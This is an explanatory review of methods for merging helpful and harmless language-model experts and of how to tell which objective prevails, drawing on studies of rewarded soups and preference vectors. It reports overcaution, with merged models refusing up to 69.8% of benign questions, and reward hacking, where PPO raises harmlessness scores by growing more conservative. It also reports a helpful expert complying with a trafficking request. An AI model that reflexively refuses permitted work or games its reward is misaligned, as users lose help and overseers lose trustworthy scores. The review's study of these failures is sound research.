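# Merging helpful and harmless language models: which objective prevails, and why

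## How fine-tuned models are merged, and how dominance is measured

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into a single network without further training. A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn its input into output, and merging does arithmetic directly on them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that a merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the models it combines, whereas an ensemble has to run all of them.

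Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a language model, the *base model*, which means training each copy further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. One copy learns to be helpful and the other to be harmless. Each copy is an *expert*. The developer then combines the two experts in equal parts and tests the result. Quite often, the merged model keeps much of one expert's gains and little of the other's, rather than about half of each or most of both. How lopsided the result looks depends partly on the merging rule and partly on the test.

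### Helpfulness and harmlessness as training objectives

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, describe helpfulness as giving accurate responses that fit the task, and harmlessness as avoiding toxic or unethical output. In training, the data determine what the two terms mean. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic collected a separate dataset for each objective. It let crowdworkers use their own judgement of both terms as they compared pairs of responses and picked the better one. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), workers on the harmlessness task wrote "red-team" prompts, meaning prompts likely to draw a harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness data therefore probably gets few examples in which refusing is the wrong answer.

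Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on requests that could do harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and explains the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized answer. Annotators ranking for helpfulness should prefer the full answer, and those ranking for harmlessness should prefer the refusal. Most everyday requests don't create this conflict. A good soup recipe, for example, is both helpful and harmless. Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, fall between these two cases. The 2022 Anthropic work found that models trained on both kinds of preference were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone, so the two objectives conflict only in part.

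Developers have several ways of turning such preferences into an expert. Many begin with a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single score. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that annotators preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected, the standard (Bradley–Terry) reward model sets

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the score and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the two scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

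*PPO* (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model's weights are adjusted to raise the score. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's output drifts from that of the starting model. *DPO* (direct preference optimization) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Some experts are instead trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses.

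### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives a broken one. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so a weight in one network has no counterpart at the same position in another. Two experts from one base inherit the same order. They also stay close together, and Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why this helps. Take a loss function (the error that training reduces) whose slope changes at a rate of at most L. The loss at the midpoint of two models then exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

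(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all the weights of each model. This is reassuring about the merge as a whole and much less so about balance. One has to apply the bound to the helpfulness loss and the harmlessness loss separately, and it allows one of them to end near its best value while the other gets much worse.

The simplest rule is the *linear merge*, a weighted average of the experts, parameter by parameter:

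θ = (1−λ)θ_helpful + λθ_harmless.

The merge weight λ is the share that goes to the harmless expert. Rewarded soups, an early method for trading off several objectives, use this same average. A second rule works with changes instead of whole models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define the *task vector* of an expert as its weights minus the base model's weights. *Task arithmetic* scales these vectors and adds them to the base:

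θ = θ_base + Σ η_i(θ_i − θ_base).

Each η_i is the scaling coefficient for expert i. In the linear merge, each expert equals the base plus its task vector τ, so the average is θ_base + (1−λ)τ_helpful + λτ_harmless. The two rules therefore give the same model when η_helpful = 1−λ and η_harmless = λ, which requires the coefficients to add up to 1.

If the coefficients don't add up to 1, the base model's weight is 1 minus their sum. Coefficients of 0.4 each leave a fifth of the base in the mix. Coefficients of 1 each apply both experts' changes at full strength, twice as much as an equal average does. Two experiments can therefore both weight their experts equally and still build quite different models. Equal weight also doesn't mean equal influence, because separately trained experts can differ several-fold in the size of their task vectors. An average halves both task vectors, so the larger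 one still contributes a larger change.

*SLERP* (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between the two sets of weights, where the linear merge cuts straight across. It first finds the angle Ω between the two experts' weight vectors, then combines them as

θ = [sin((1−λ)Ω)/sin Ω] θ_helpful + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] θ_harmless.

SLERP is meant to stop the merged vector from shrinking, as an average does when the vectors point in different directions. Experts fine-tuned from the same base need almost no such correction. SLERP normally works on the full weights, which fine-tuning barely changes, so the two weight vectors are nearly parallel even if the task vectors are unrelated. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) applied SLERP to two fine-tuned copies of a small model, and the weights were so close to parallel that the merging software used the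 linear rule instead. The software does this when the cosine is above 0.9995. At that threshold, SLERP with equal weights would multiply each expert by about 0.50006 instead of 0.5, so SLERP and linear results from such a pair are effectively the same result.

### TIES and DARE

When task vectors are averaged, opposite changes can cancel. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces *TIES*, a method designed to prevent this. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20% by default) and setting the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total, ignoring zeros. Finally, it scales the result and adds it to the base model.

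If the harmless expert raised a parameter by 0.9 and the helpful expert lowered it by 0.2, a linear merge at equal weights changes it by (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = +0.35. Under TIES, assuming both changes survive trimming, they sum to +0.7, so the elected sign is positive. TIES then averages only the changes with that sign, which leaves +0.9. With a scaling factor of 1, the merged parameter has the same value as in the harmless expert, and the helpful expert's change is discarded. If the helpful expert had instead raised the parameter by 0.2, TIES would have averaged both changes and given +0.55, the same as the linear merge.

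The rule can therefore favour the larger change, whatever the two experts learned. Song and Zheng call the election "majority voting", but their formula adds up sizes, and counting votes between two experts would produce a tie at every conflict. *SimMerge* (2026) gives a two-model version in which, where the signs conflict, the larger entry is used and the merge weight plays no part. That version also trims both models by one fixed threshold, which removes more from the model with smaller entries. Yadav and colleagues rank changes within each task vector, so their trimming does not penalise an expert whose changes are all small. In their method, larger changes gain their advantage at the election.

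Winning parameter conflicts doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour survives the merge. Yadav and colleagues also found, across eleven task-specific models, that keeping only the top 20% of each task vector performed about as well as keeping all of it. Most individual changes therefore matter little, and a count of won conflicts doesn't show whether they included the important changes.

*DARE* is applied to the task vectors before another rule merges them. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) delete each change at random with probability p and divide the remaining changes by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change the same. With p = 0.9, the +0.9 in the example becomes +9.0 one time in ten and zero otherwise, while the −0.2 becomes −2.0 or zero with the same probabilities. Both changes remain only 1% of the time, so they seldom conflict. If a linear merge follows,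 the expected result is still +0.35. If TIES follows and trims nothing more, the merged value comes from the larger change 10% of the time and from the smaller one 9% of the time, so the expected result is +0.72. Random deletion therefore reduces the larger change's advantage but doesn't remove it.

The numbers in the example are far larger than real ones. Yu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning typically changes a weight by less than 0.002, and that DARE can delete 90% of these changes, sometimes 99%, with little damage to the model. DARE no longer worked once further pre-training had increased the changes to around 0.03.

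### Share kept and dominance

To say that one objective prevailed, one needs a common measure for both. Ilharco and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy by the expert's, and *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) does the same. On this measure, merges of two image classifiers kept 98.9% of the experts' accuracy on average. The trouble is that the base model gets credit too. For the largest image model that Ilharco and colleagues used, average accuracy over eight tasks was 64.8% before fine-tuning and 94.0% after. A merge that threw away everything the experts had learned would still score 69%. Subtracting the base removes this free credit:

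share kept = (merged score − base score) / (expert score − base score).

A share kept of 1 means the merged model matches the expert, 0 means it does no better than the base model, and a negative value means it does worse. *Dominance* means that one objective has a clearly larger share kept than the other at equal merge weights. For example, if the base model scores 40 on a helpfulness test, the helpful expert 60 and the merged model 44, the share kept for helpfulness is 0.2. If the base model scores 30 on a harmlessness test, the harmless expert 90 and the merged model 84, the share kept for harmlessness is 0.9, so harmlessness dominates.

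There is no agreed threshold for "clearly", but the gap should at least be larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The measure is also unreliable when an expert barely improves on its base. If the gain is only two points, one point of noise can shift the share by 50 percentage points. And if a test has a low ceiling, a merged model can get full marks even when it shows the behaviour much more weakly than the expert does.

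Raw scores from two reward models can't be meaningfully compared, because each model's zero point is arbitrary. The formula for the reward model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves the fit to the preference data unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, likewise describe the true reward as recoverable only up to an additive constant. If a merged model scores 2.1 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness, we can't conclude from those scores that it is more helpful than harmless.

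Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models trained on both objectives gave scores bunched closer to zero than single-objective models did, even on pairs they ranked correctly.

Share kept deals with both problems if the base model, the expert and the merged model answer the same prompts, because the subtractions cancel the unknown constant and the division cancels the unit of measurement. But equal increases in reward may not be equal improvements. A gain of about 2.3 raises a response's chance of beating a reference response from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Wang and colleagues remark that a person would see little difference in the second case if the reference was already good.

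### Why refusals need a second count

Many experiments measure harmlessness as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as their standard for a good enough harmless response. No stock reply would work for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt to set that standard.

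*Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *XSTest* (2023) measures it with safe prompts that models tend to mistake for unsafe ones, and one Llama 2 set-up fully refused 38% of them. Tanwar and Atanasova used XSTest comparisons to test reward models built on small language models. The models trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness data preferred the right response in 98.67% of the comparisons that called for a refusal, but in only 5.76% of those that called for an answer. For the helpfulness-only models, the figures were 11.51% and 91.36%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so 5.76% suggests a consistent preference for refusing. These results come from reward models rather than a chatbot, but PPO would train a chatbot to give the responses that such reward models prefer.

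Over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests need to be measured separately. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful requests. Because the models differ in many ways, the lack of correlation does not show that safety training has no effect on over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that R2D, one of the safety methods it tested, achieved high refusal of harmful requests but often greatly increased refusals of benign ones.

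That paper also combines the two rates into one F1 score, which rises when a model refuses harmful requests and falls when it refuses benign ones. The single score is convenient but lenient, because a model that refuses everything still scores 0.67 out of 1 when there are equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) instead compares safe and unsafe prompts of the same type and separates full refusals from partial ones. For a merged model, the simplest option is to report both rates, as Choudhary and colleagues do, along with those of the base model and both experts. If refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal have both risen to the harmless expert's level, the merge may have preserved little more than a general tendency to refuse.

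## Helpful and harmless models trained on the same preference data

Annotators can judge the same pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A developer then trains one copy of the base model on each set of labels, which produces a helpful expert and a harmless expert. Because both experts train on the same prompts and responses, a difference in that text can't explain why one objective prevails after the merge.

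### Rewarded soups

The usual way to merge such experts comes from *Rewarded soups* by Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023). They started from an instruction-tuned version of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B. For each task, they chose two reward models, used PPO to train one copy of the model on each, and averaged the two copies at values of λ from 0 to 1.

Their working hypothesis was that, for every reward R_k and every set of merge weights λ_i,

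R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i).

The merged model should do at least as well on each reward as a straight line between the experts' scores would predict. On a plot of one reward against the other, the merged models should form a curve, or front, above the line joining the two experts. Rame and colleagues found such a front in summarization, question answering, review writing and a chat assistant task.

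They also compared the soups with joint training, in which PPO raises a weighted sum of the two rewards from the start. On two summarization tasks, they traced both fronts in full and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The soups took two training runs and roughly matched joint training, which took a whole series of runs. The soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 for joint training on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

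However, none of these language tasks set helpfulness against harmlessness. In the news task, one reward model scored summaries for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. In the assistant task, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy, and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. It is much easier to increase two rewards together when they measure nearly the same quality. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) give some idea of how much this matters in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, although they trained on both objectives jointly. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting in their main set-up. Helpfulness and concision favoured different responses in 77.4% of pairs, and no weighting improved both.

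A front above the line is also little evidence of balance between the two objectives, because the model at λ = 0.5 can sit anywhere along it. In an image-captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, one reward changed linearly with λ and the other quadratically, so the same step in λ had different effects on the two rewards.

The theory behind soups allows much larger imbalances. Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses approximately hold when each reward is a quadratic function of the weights. Take the simplest case, in which each reward is highest at its own expert and falls with the squared distance from it, equally in all directions. Let a be the length of the helpful task vector, b the length of the harmless one, and D the distance between the two experts. An equal merge lies D/2 from each expert, which gives

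share kept (helpful) = 1 − D²/(4a²) and share kept (harmless) = 1 − D²/(4b²).

If the task vectors are perpendicular, D² = a² + b². With vectors of equal length, both objectives keep half of their gains. If the harmless vector is twice as long as the helpful one, harmlessness keeps 69% of its gain and helpfulness falls to −25%, worse than the base model. Both rewards would still lie above the straight line, so this merge would pass the test in *Rewarded soups* even though harmlessness clearly dominated. Real rewards are not this simple, but the example shows why a good front is not evidence of an even merge.

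### A soup and two kinds of preference vector

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) merged helpful models with harmless ones in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human preferences for the two objectives and about 74,000 training examples. They started from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and first fine-tuned each on general instructions. These fine-tuned versions are the base models here.

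Liang and colleagues made a rewarded soup as one of their comparisons. They trained one copy with PPO on a helpfulness reward model and another on a harmlessness reward model, then averaged the two copies at λ = 0.5.

Their own method starts from four models for each base, all trained with DPO. The helpful and harmless models learn from the original labels. The unhelpful and harmful models learn from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that the response annotators rejected becomes the preferred one. Subtracting one model from the other gives a *preference vector*:

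φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful,
φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful.

Both vectors are then added to the base model with a coefficient η of 1.

A preference vector is therefore the difference between two task vectors. The subtraction removes whatever the two models learned in common, such as the general style of the dataset, and leaves what depends on the labels. It also makes the vector longer. At the first step of DPO training, swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient, so the two models' weights move in opposite directions. If they continued in those directions and moved equally far, the preference vector would be twice as long as the helpful expert's task vector. Adding it at η = 1 would apply four times as much change as an equal average of the same experts, which halves each task vector. Actual training is unlikely to be so symmetric, but adding a preference vector is still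 a stronger intervention than making a soup.

Liang and colleagues also report vectors built from PPO models, which helps to separate the effect of the training method from that of the merging method. Three of their other comparison models involve no merging. The method from *Safe RLHF* uses PPO to raise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. BFPO is a DPO-style method that ranks responses on both objectives at once. "DPO-safe-first" follows the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise.

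Two public models from the *Safe RLHF* project scored the responses, one for helpfulness and one for the "cost" of harm. The harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so zero is the boundary between the two. A positive harmlessness score means the average response falls on the safe side.

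Liang and colleagues tested over-refusal separately by asking each model 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. These are ordinary factual questions that rarely call for a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), following instructions to count disclaimers and deflections as signs of refusal. The resulting rates therefore probably include some hedged answers as well as outright refusals.

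The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in order of harmlessness.

| Model | Training | Merged? | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | DPO | no | 0.739 | −1.594 | 6.5% |
| DPO-safe-first | DPO | no | 0.718 | −0.445 | 6.7% |
| DPO vectors | DPO | yes | 2.003 | 3.250 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | PPO | no | 1.577 | 5.444 | 21.2% |
| Soup | PPO | yes | 1.814 | 5.573 | 18.9% |
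| PPO vectors | PPO | yes | 2.474 | 5.926 | 69.8% |

### Did harmlessness prevail in the soup?

The reward models score the soup far higher than the DPO vectors on harmlessness and only slightly lower on helpfulness. If these gaps were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the soup's response would be judged more harmless about 91% of the time, and the DPO vectors' response more helpful about 55% of the time.

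Human readers reached nearly the opposite result. Liang and colleagues had volunteers, all computer science or engineering students, rank the answers of four models without knowing which model wrote each one. The soup's win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons it won, was 0.384 for helpfulness and 0.586 for harmlessness. The DPO vectors' win rates were 0.775 and 0.522. The average over the four models is 0.5. The volunteers found the two merges almost equally harmless but the soup much less helpful.

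The human test was small, with 50 questions for each objective and a few more than three people ranking each one. Still, a 39-point gap in helpfulness is hard to explain by chance alone, and it is consistent with the higher refusal rate. The reward model may score cautious answers too highly.

In a separate rating of helpfulness from 1 to 10, GPT-4o gave both Llama-3.1-8B merges 6.530. An example in the paper suggests why its ratings might differ from people's. Someone asks how to make an ex-partner regret breaking up with them, and the model replies that this would be "unethical and illegal" and could lead to criminal charges. GPT-4o judged the response favourably, but the human readers did not. Liang and colleagues observe that GPT-4o tended to favour complete answers, while people cared more about whether the first sentences addressed the question. An automatic judge that gives high scores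 to long, well-written lectures will miss much of the helpfulness lost to over-refusal.

The Mistral-7B soup looks more lopsided, scoring −1.805 for helpfulness and 2.900 for harmlessness, against 1.342 and 2.465 for the DPO vectors. By the same Bradley–Terry reading, the DPO vectors would give the more helpful answer about 96% of the time, with little difference in harmlessness. Here GPT-4o also rated the DPO vectors higher, at 5.768 against 5.199 for the soup.

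On Mistral, the unmerged Safe RLHF model scored even lower than the soup on both helpfulness (−3.688) and harmlessness (1.692). PPO training with these settings seems to have gone badly on Mistral before any weights were combined, so the soup's poor scores may come from its experts rather than from the averaging.

The paper's tables don't give separate scores for the two PPO experts, so we can't calculate how much of each expert's gain any soup kept. That share would settle which objective prevails. The tables do give the base model's scores for Llama-3.2-3B, which were 0.248 for helpfulness and −2.272 for harmlessness. Relative to the base model, the soup gained 0.208 in helpfulness and 7.029 in harmlessness, while the DPO vectors gained 1.137 and 5.857.

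The two scales have different units, so comparing the merges on one scale at a time is safer. The soup achieved 18% of the vectors' gain in helpfulness and 120% of their gain in harmlessness. This is the best sign of dominance in the paper, but we can't tell from it whether the averaging lost helpfulness or the helpful PPO expert had little to contribute.

### Over-optimisation of harmlessness

Liang and colleagues attribute the soup's caution to reward hacking. They suggest that PPO over-optimises harmlessness, so the model keeps raising its harmlessness score by becoming more conservative, past the point where this is useful. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit during training, so on this account it should produce less extreme experts.

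The comparison between the two sets of vectors, which were merged the same way but trained differently, is the best evidence for this. Refusal of benign questions rises from 10.1% with DPO to 69.8% with PPO. A developer who looked only at the reward scores would choose the PPO vectors, which have the highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the table, and would get an assistant that is nearly useless for ordinary factual questions.

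Harmlessness rises by 3.7 points from DPO-safe-first to the DPO vectors, and refusals rise by 3.4 percentage points. From the soup to the PPO vectors, harmlessness rises by less than 0.4 points while refusals rise by 51 percentage points. This is roughly the pattern expected from over-optimisation, in which the score almost stops improving while the behaviour keeps getting worse.

The Safe RLHF model also supports the account. It refused 21.2% of the benign questions, slightly more than the soup, even though it wasn't merged with another model. Averaging therefore isn't required to make these models over-cautious.

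However, training method can't be the whole explanation. In the same table, the soup refuses 18.9% of the benign questions and the PPO vectors refuse 69.8%, though both come from PPO models. They differ in how they are merged. The soup averages the experts, while the vectors subtract an opposite model and apply the result at full strength. A developer could probably make the PPO vectors refuse much less often just by lowering η.

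The PPO and DPO experts may also differ in how far they moved from the base model. Liang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00001 for PPO and 0.000001 for DPO. A learning rate ten times higher usually means larger changes to the weights, although the number of training steps matters too. If the PPO vectors are much longer, we can't tell from the refusal rates whether PPO over-optimises or produces a larger change.

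Refusals also rise with harmlessness across nearly the whole table, whatever the training method. The unmerged DPO models refuse least and are also the least safe, with negative harmlessness scores. So part of the contrast between PPO and DPO may just be that the PPO models went further along an ordinary trade-off. This could explain the difference between 10.1% and 18.9%, but the jump to 69.8% is too large.

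Harmlessness may not be the only objective being over-optimised. If it were, the helpfulness score would probably suffer, but the PPO vectors have the best one. PPO trains directly against reward models, and the models that grade the results learned from closely related preference data. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that the *Safe RLHF* scoring models were built on a family of datasets that includes PKU-SafeRLHF. A PPO expert could therefore learn habits that raise both its training reward and its grades, on both objectives. Refusing may be one of those habits, since a polite refusal of a risky prompt can look quite helpful.

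The explanation would be fairly easy to test by saving the PPO experts at several points during training, merging each pair in the same way, and tracking refusals alongside human judgements of safety. If Liang and colleagues are right, the early merges should be nearly as safe as the late ones and refuse far fewer benign questions. Rescaling all the task vectors to the same length before merging would show how much of the effect is due to their length.

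### Overlap between the two objectives

The DPO vectors kept both objectives reasonably well, perhaps partly because they point in somewhat similar directions. Liang and colleagues measured the cosine between the helpful and harmless vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Averaged over three random seeds, it was 0.382 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.396 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.339 for Mistral-7B. Unrelated vectors with billions of entries would have a cosine very close to 0.

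Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the objectives are partly aligned, so the vectors interfere less when added. The overlap could also come from the dataset. Whenever annotators judged the same response both more helpful and more harmless, the two experts received an identical training example, which would produce some overlap even if helpfulness and harmlessness had little in common as ideas. Experts trained on two separate datasets, such as the ones behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, might overlap much less.

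In the simple quadratic setting above, overlap between the task vectors improves the merge for both objectives. Two task vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.396 would each keep about 70% of their gains in an equal average, compared with 50% if they were perpendicular. Overlap doesn't favour either objective unless the vectors differ in length.

At full strength, though, the overlap also means that adding the helpful vector pushes the model further in the harmless direction. If the two vectors are equally long, together they move the model 1.4 times as far in that direction as the harmless vector does alone. One of the paper's sample conversations may show this effect. A user asks how to design the escape from a convenience store in a game about robbing one. With only the harmless vector, the model says that a real escape would fail but still suggests hidden pathways for the player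 to find. With both vectors, it refuses, saying that the user can't design a game involving "any form of cruel behaviour, simulated or otherwise". This is a single, selected example, but it suggests that adding the helpful vector doesn't always make a merged model more helpful.

Another example uses the positive and negative halves of each vector separately. When asked how to traffic people by force or deception, the model with only the positive helpful half complied, while the model with only the positive harmless half called it unacceptable. The helpful expert seems to have learned to answer questions, including ones it shouldn't. In such cases the two objectives conflict directly, despite the positive cosine.

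Liang and colleagues also varied the two coefficients separately on Llama-3.1-8B, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, including settings that used only one vector. They describe the trade-off between the objectives as minimal over this range. A finer grid from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, where raising one coefficient didn't consistently help the other objective. Both grids use reward-model scores, which could easily miss the kind of over-refusal seen on TruthfulQA.

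Adding more objectives can also shift the balance, though it is difficult to see a stable ranking in the results. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding a third vector for psychologically supportive answers lowered helpfulness from 1.385 to 1.037 and harmlessness from 3.585 to 2.909. These drops erased 31% of the two-vector merge's helpfulness gain over the base model and 12% of its harmlessness gain, so harmlessness held up better. Adding a fourth vector, for answering openly as an AI system, raised helpfulness to 1.607, above its two-vector level, while harmlessness rose to 3.163 but stayed below its two-vector level.

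Most of these scores come from single training runs. Liang and colleagues repeated the DPO training with three seeds and got nearly identical vectors, with cosines between 0.979 and 0.999. The direction of the DPO vectors therefore seems stable, but the merged models' scores and refusal rates could still vary between runs. The repeats also don't cover the soup, whose experts were trained with PPO. Reinforcement learning is often less stable from run to run, so the Mistral soup in particular could be an unlucky one.

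### Where the balance tips

An experiment with one merge weight can't show whether an objective prevails at every weight or only near λ = 0.5. That would require merging a purely helpful expert with a purely harmless one at many values of λ and scoring both objectives each time. Recent work seems to lack such a sweep, although several studies come close.

Predicting how merged models perform might not take many measurements. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) fit a quadratic curve to the performance of merged models, measuring only the individual experts and equal-weight pairs. For two experts, this means measuring at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. They report accurate predictions for unmeasured mixtures of several experts on two model architectures. But their curve describes aggregate performance, which can rise while one objective collapses. Predicting which objective prevails would require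 a separate curve for each.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does contain a sweep, but it is between helpfulness and verbosity. *Merge and Guide* (2025) drops the assumption that a user's preferred balance can serve directly as the merge weight. Instead, it finds the merge coefficients by solving linear equations that link the models' rewards to the user's preferences, and some of these coefficients are negative. A negative coefficient moves the merged model away from one of its components, to a point that no weighted average could reach.

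The most relevant numbers come from Tsoi and Dönmez, who fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They used a DPO-style method to train a series of models, with a weight w that sets the importance of helpfulness from 0 (only harmlessness counts) to 1 (only helpfulness counts). They then merged each model in equal proportions with its neighbour in the series.

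If neither objective had an advantage, each merge should be about halfway between its two parents on both scores. The table shows how far each merge moved from the more harmless parent towards the more helpful one, calculated from the mean scores that Tsoi and Dönmez report.

| Helpfulness weights of the two parents | Progress on helpfulness | Progress on cost of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 41% | 47% |
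| 0.2 and 0.4 | 29% | 61% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 38% | 46% |

On average, the merges took on 42% of the extra helpfulness and 52% of the extra harm, as measured by cost. They show no tipping point and nothing like the imbalance in the Mistral soup. Contrary to the hypothesis in *Rewarded soups*, helpfulness fell below the straight line between the parents in four of the five merges, though mostly by small amounts.

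These are easy merges, because neighbouring models had similar training objectives. Even the first row mixes a harmlessness-only model with one trained with 80% of the weight on harmlessness. Merging the two ends of the series directly could give quite different results. Tsoi and Dönmez also merged LoRA adapters, which express each weight change as a product of two smaller matrices. They averaged the corresponding matrices separately, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products, so the result is similar to a linear merge but not exactly one.

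The series was also noisy. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, and the model trained directly at w = 0.9 scored 4.75 for helpfulness, while the one at w = 0.8 scored 5.80. More weight on helpfulness should not make a model less helpful, so differences of about a point may be noise. Most of the merges' differences from the halfway mark are smaller than that.

Length can also distort the scores. In another part of their study, Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, and every model seemed to get worse at honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The models also wrote very long, repetitive text. When the researchers regenerated the answers with a control on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, and much of the apparent conflict disappeared. They didn't report the same check for the merged models, so some of the trade-off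 between helpfulness and harmlessness could come from the length and repetition of the answers rather than their content.

The series does show one clear shift, in the cost of harm, where values below zero are safe. The harmlessness-only model had an average cost of −2.37, and its merge with the w = 0.2 model was still just safe at −0.29. The w = 0.2 model itself had a cost of 2.10, and the cost kept rising from there to 13.20 at w = 1. A fairly small amount of helpfulness training was enough to make the average response unsafe, at least on these prompts, some of which were adversarial. Training on much the same kind of preference data can favor either objective. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the unmerged DPO models were also unsafe, while the PPO soup was safe but refused too often.

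## Whether refusing is easier to learn and express than helping

One explanation for over-cautious merges is that refusing is easier to learn than helping, so training pushes a model further towards harmlessness than towards helpfulness. The claim predates the merges and comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described training an assistant on both objectives.

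### The 2022 claim

Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team came to believe that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They reasoned that a model can probably score very well on red-team prompts by replying with something like "I can't answer that". This only requires learning to recognise harmful requests, whereas a helpful answer needs content specific to each prompt.

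They checked this with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. At intervals during reinforcement learning, they sampled its responses to held-out prompts and scored them with the reward model used to train it. On red-team prompts, its responses ended up scoring at the top of the reward model's range for the harmlessness data. On helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed within the ordinary range for the helpfulness data, so it probably still had room to improve in helpfulness.

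This shows how far each objective had got, but not how quickly the model learned it. The paper also contains a rival explanation. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers picked the *more harmful* of two responses, steering the conversation in a worse direction. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, none of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Their data couldn't teach this, so a flat refusal was about the best response a model could learn. If this is right, refusing was easy partly because of how Anthropic collected the data. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

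Another experiment in the paper supports the idea that harmful requests are easy to recognise. Bai and colleagues built a detector that measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples, the best version scored a random red-team prompt higher than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%, and even a model with 13 million parameters reached 86%. However, red-team prompts differ from everyday requests in many ways, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous would be a much harder test.

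Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in every mixture. Models trained on either objective alone did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness errors from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply the right standard to each.

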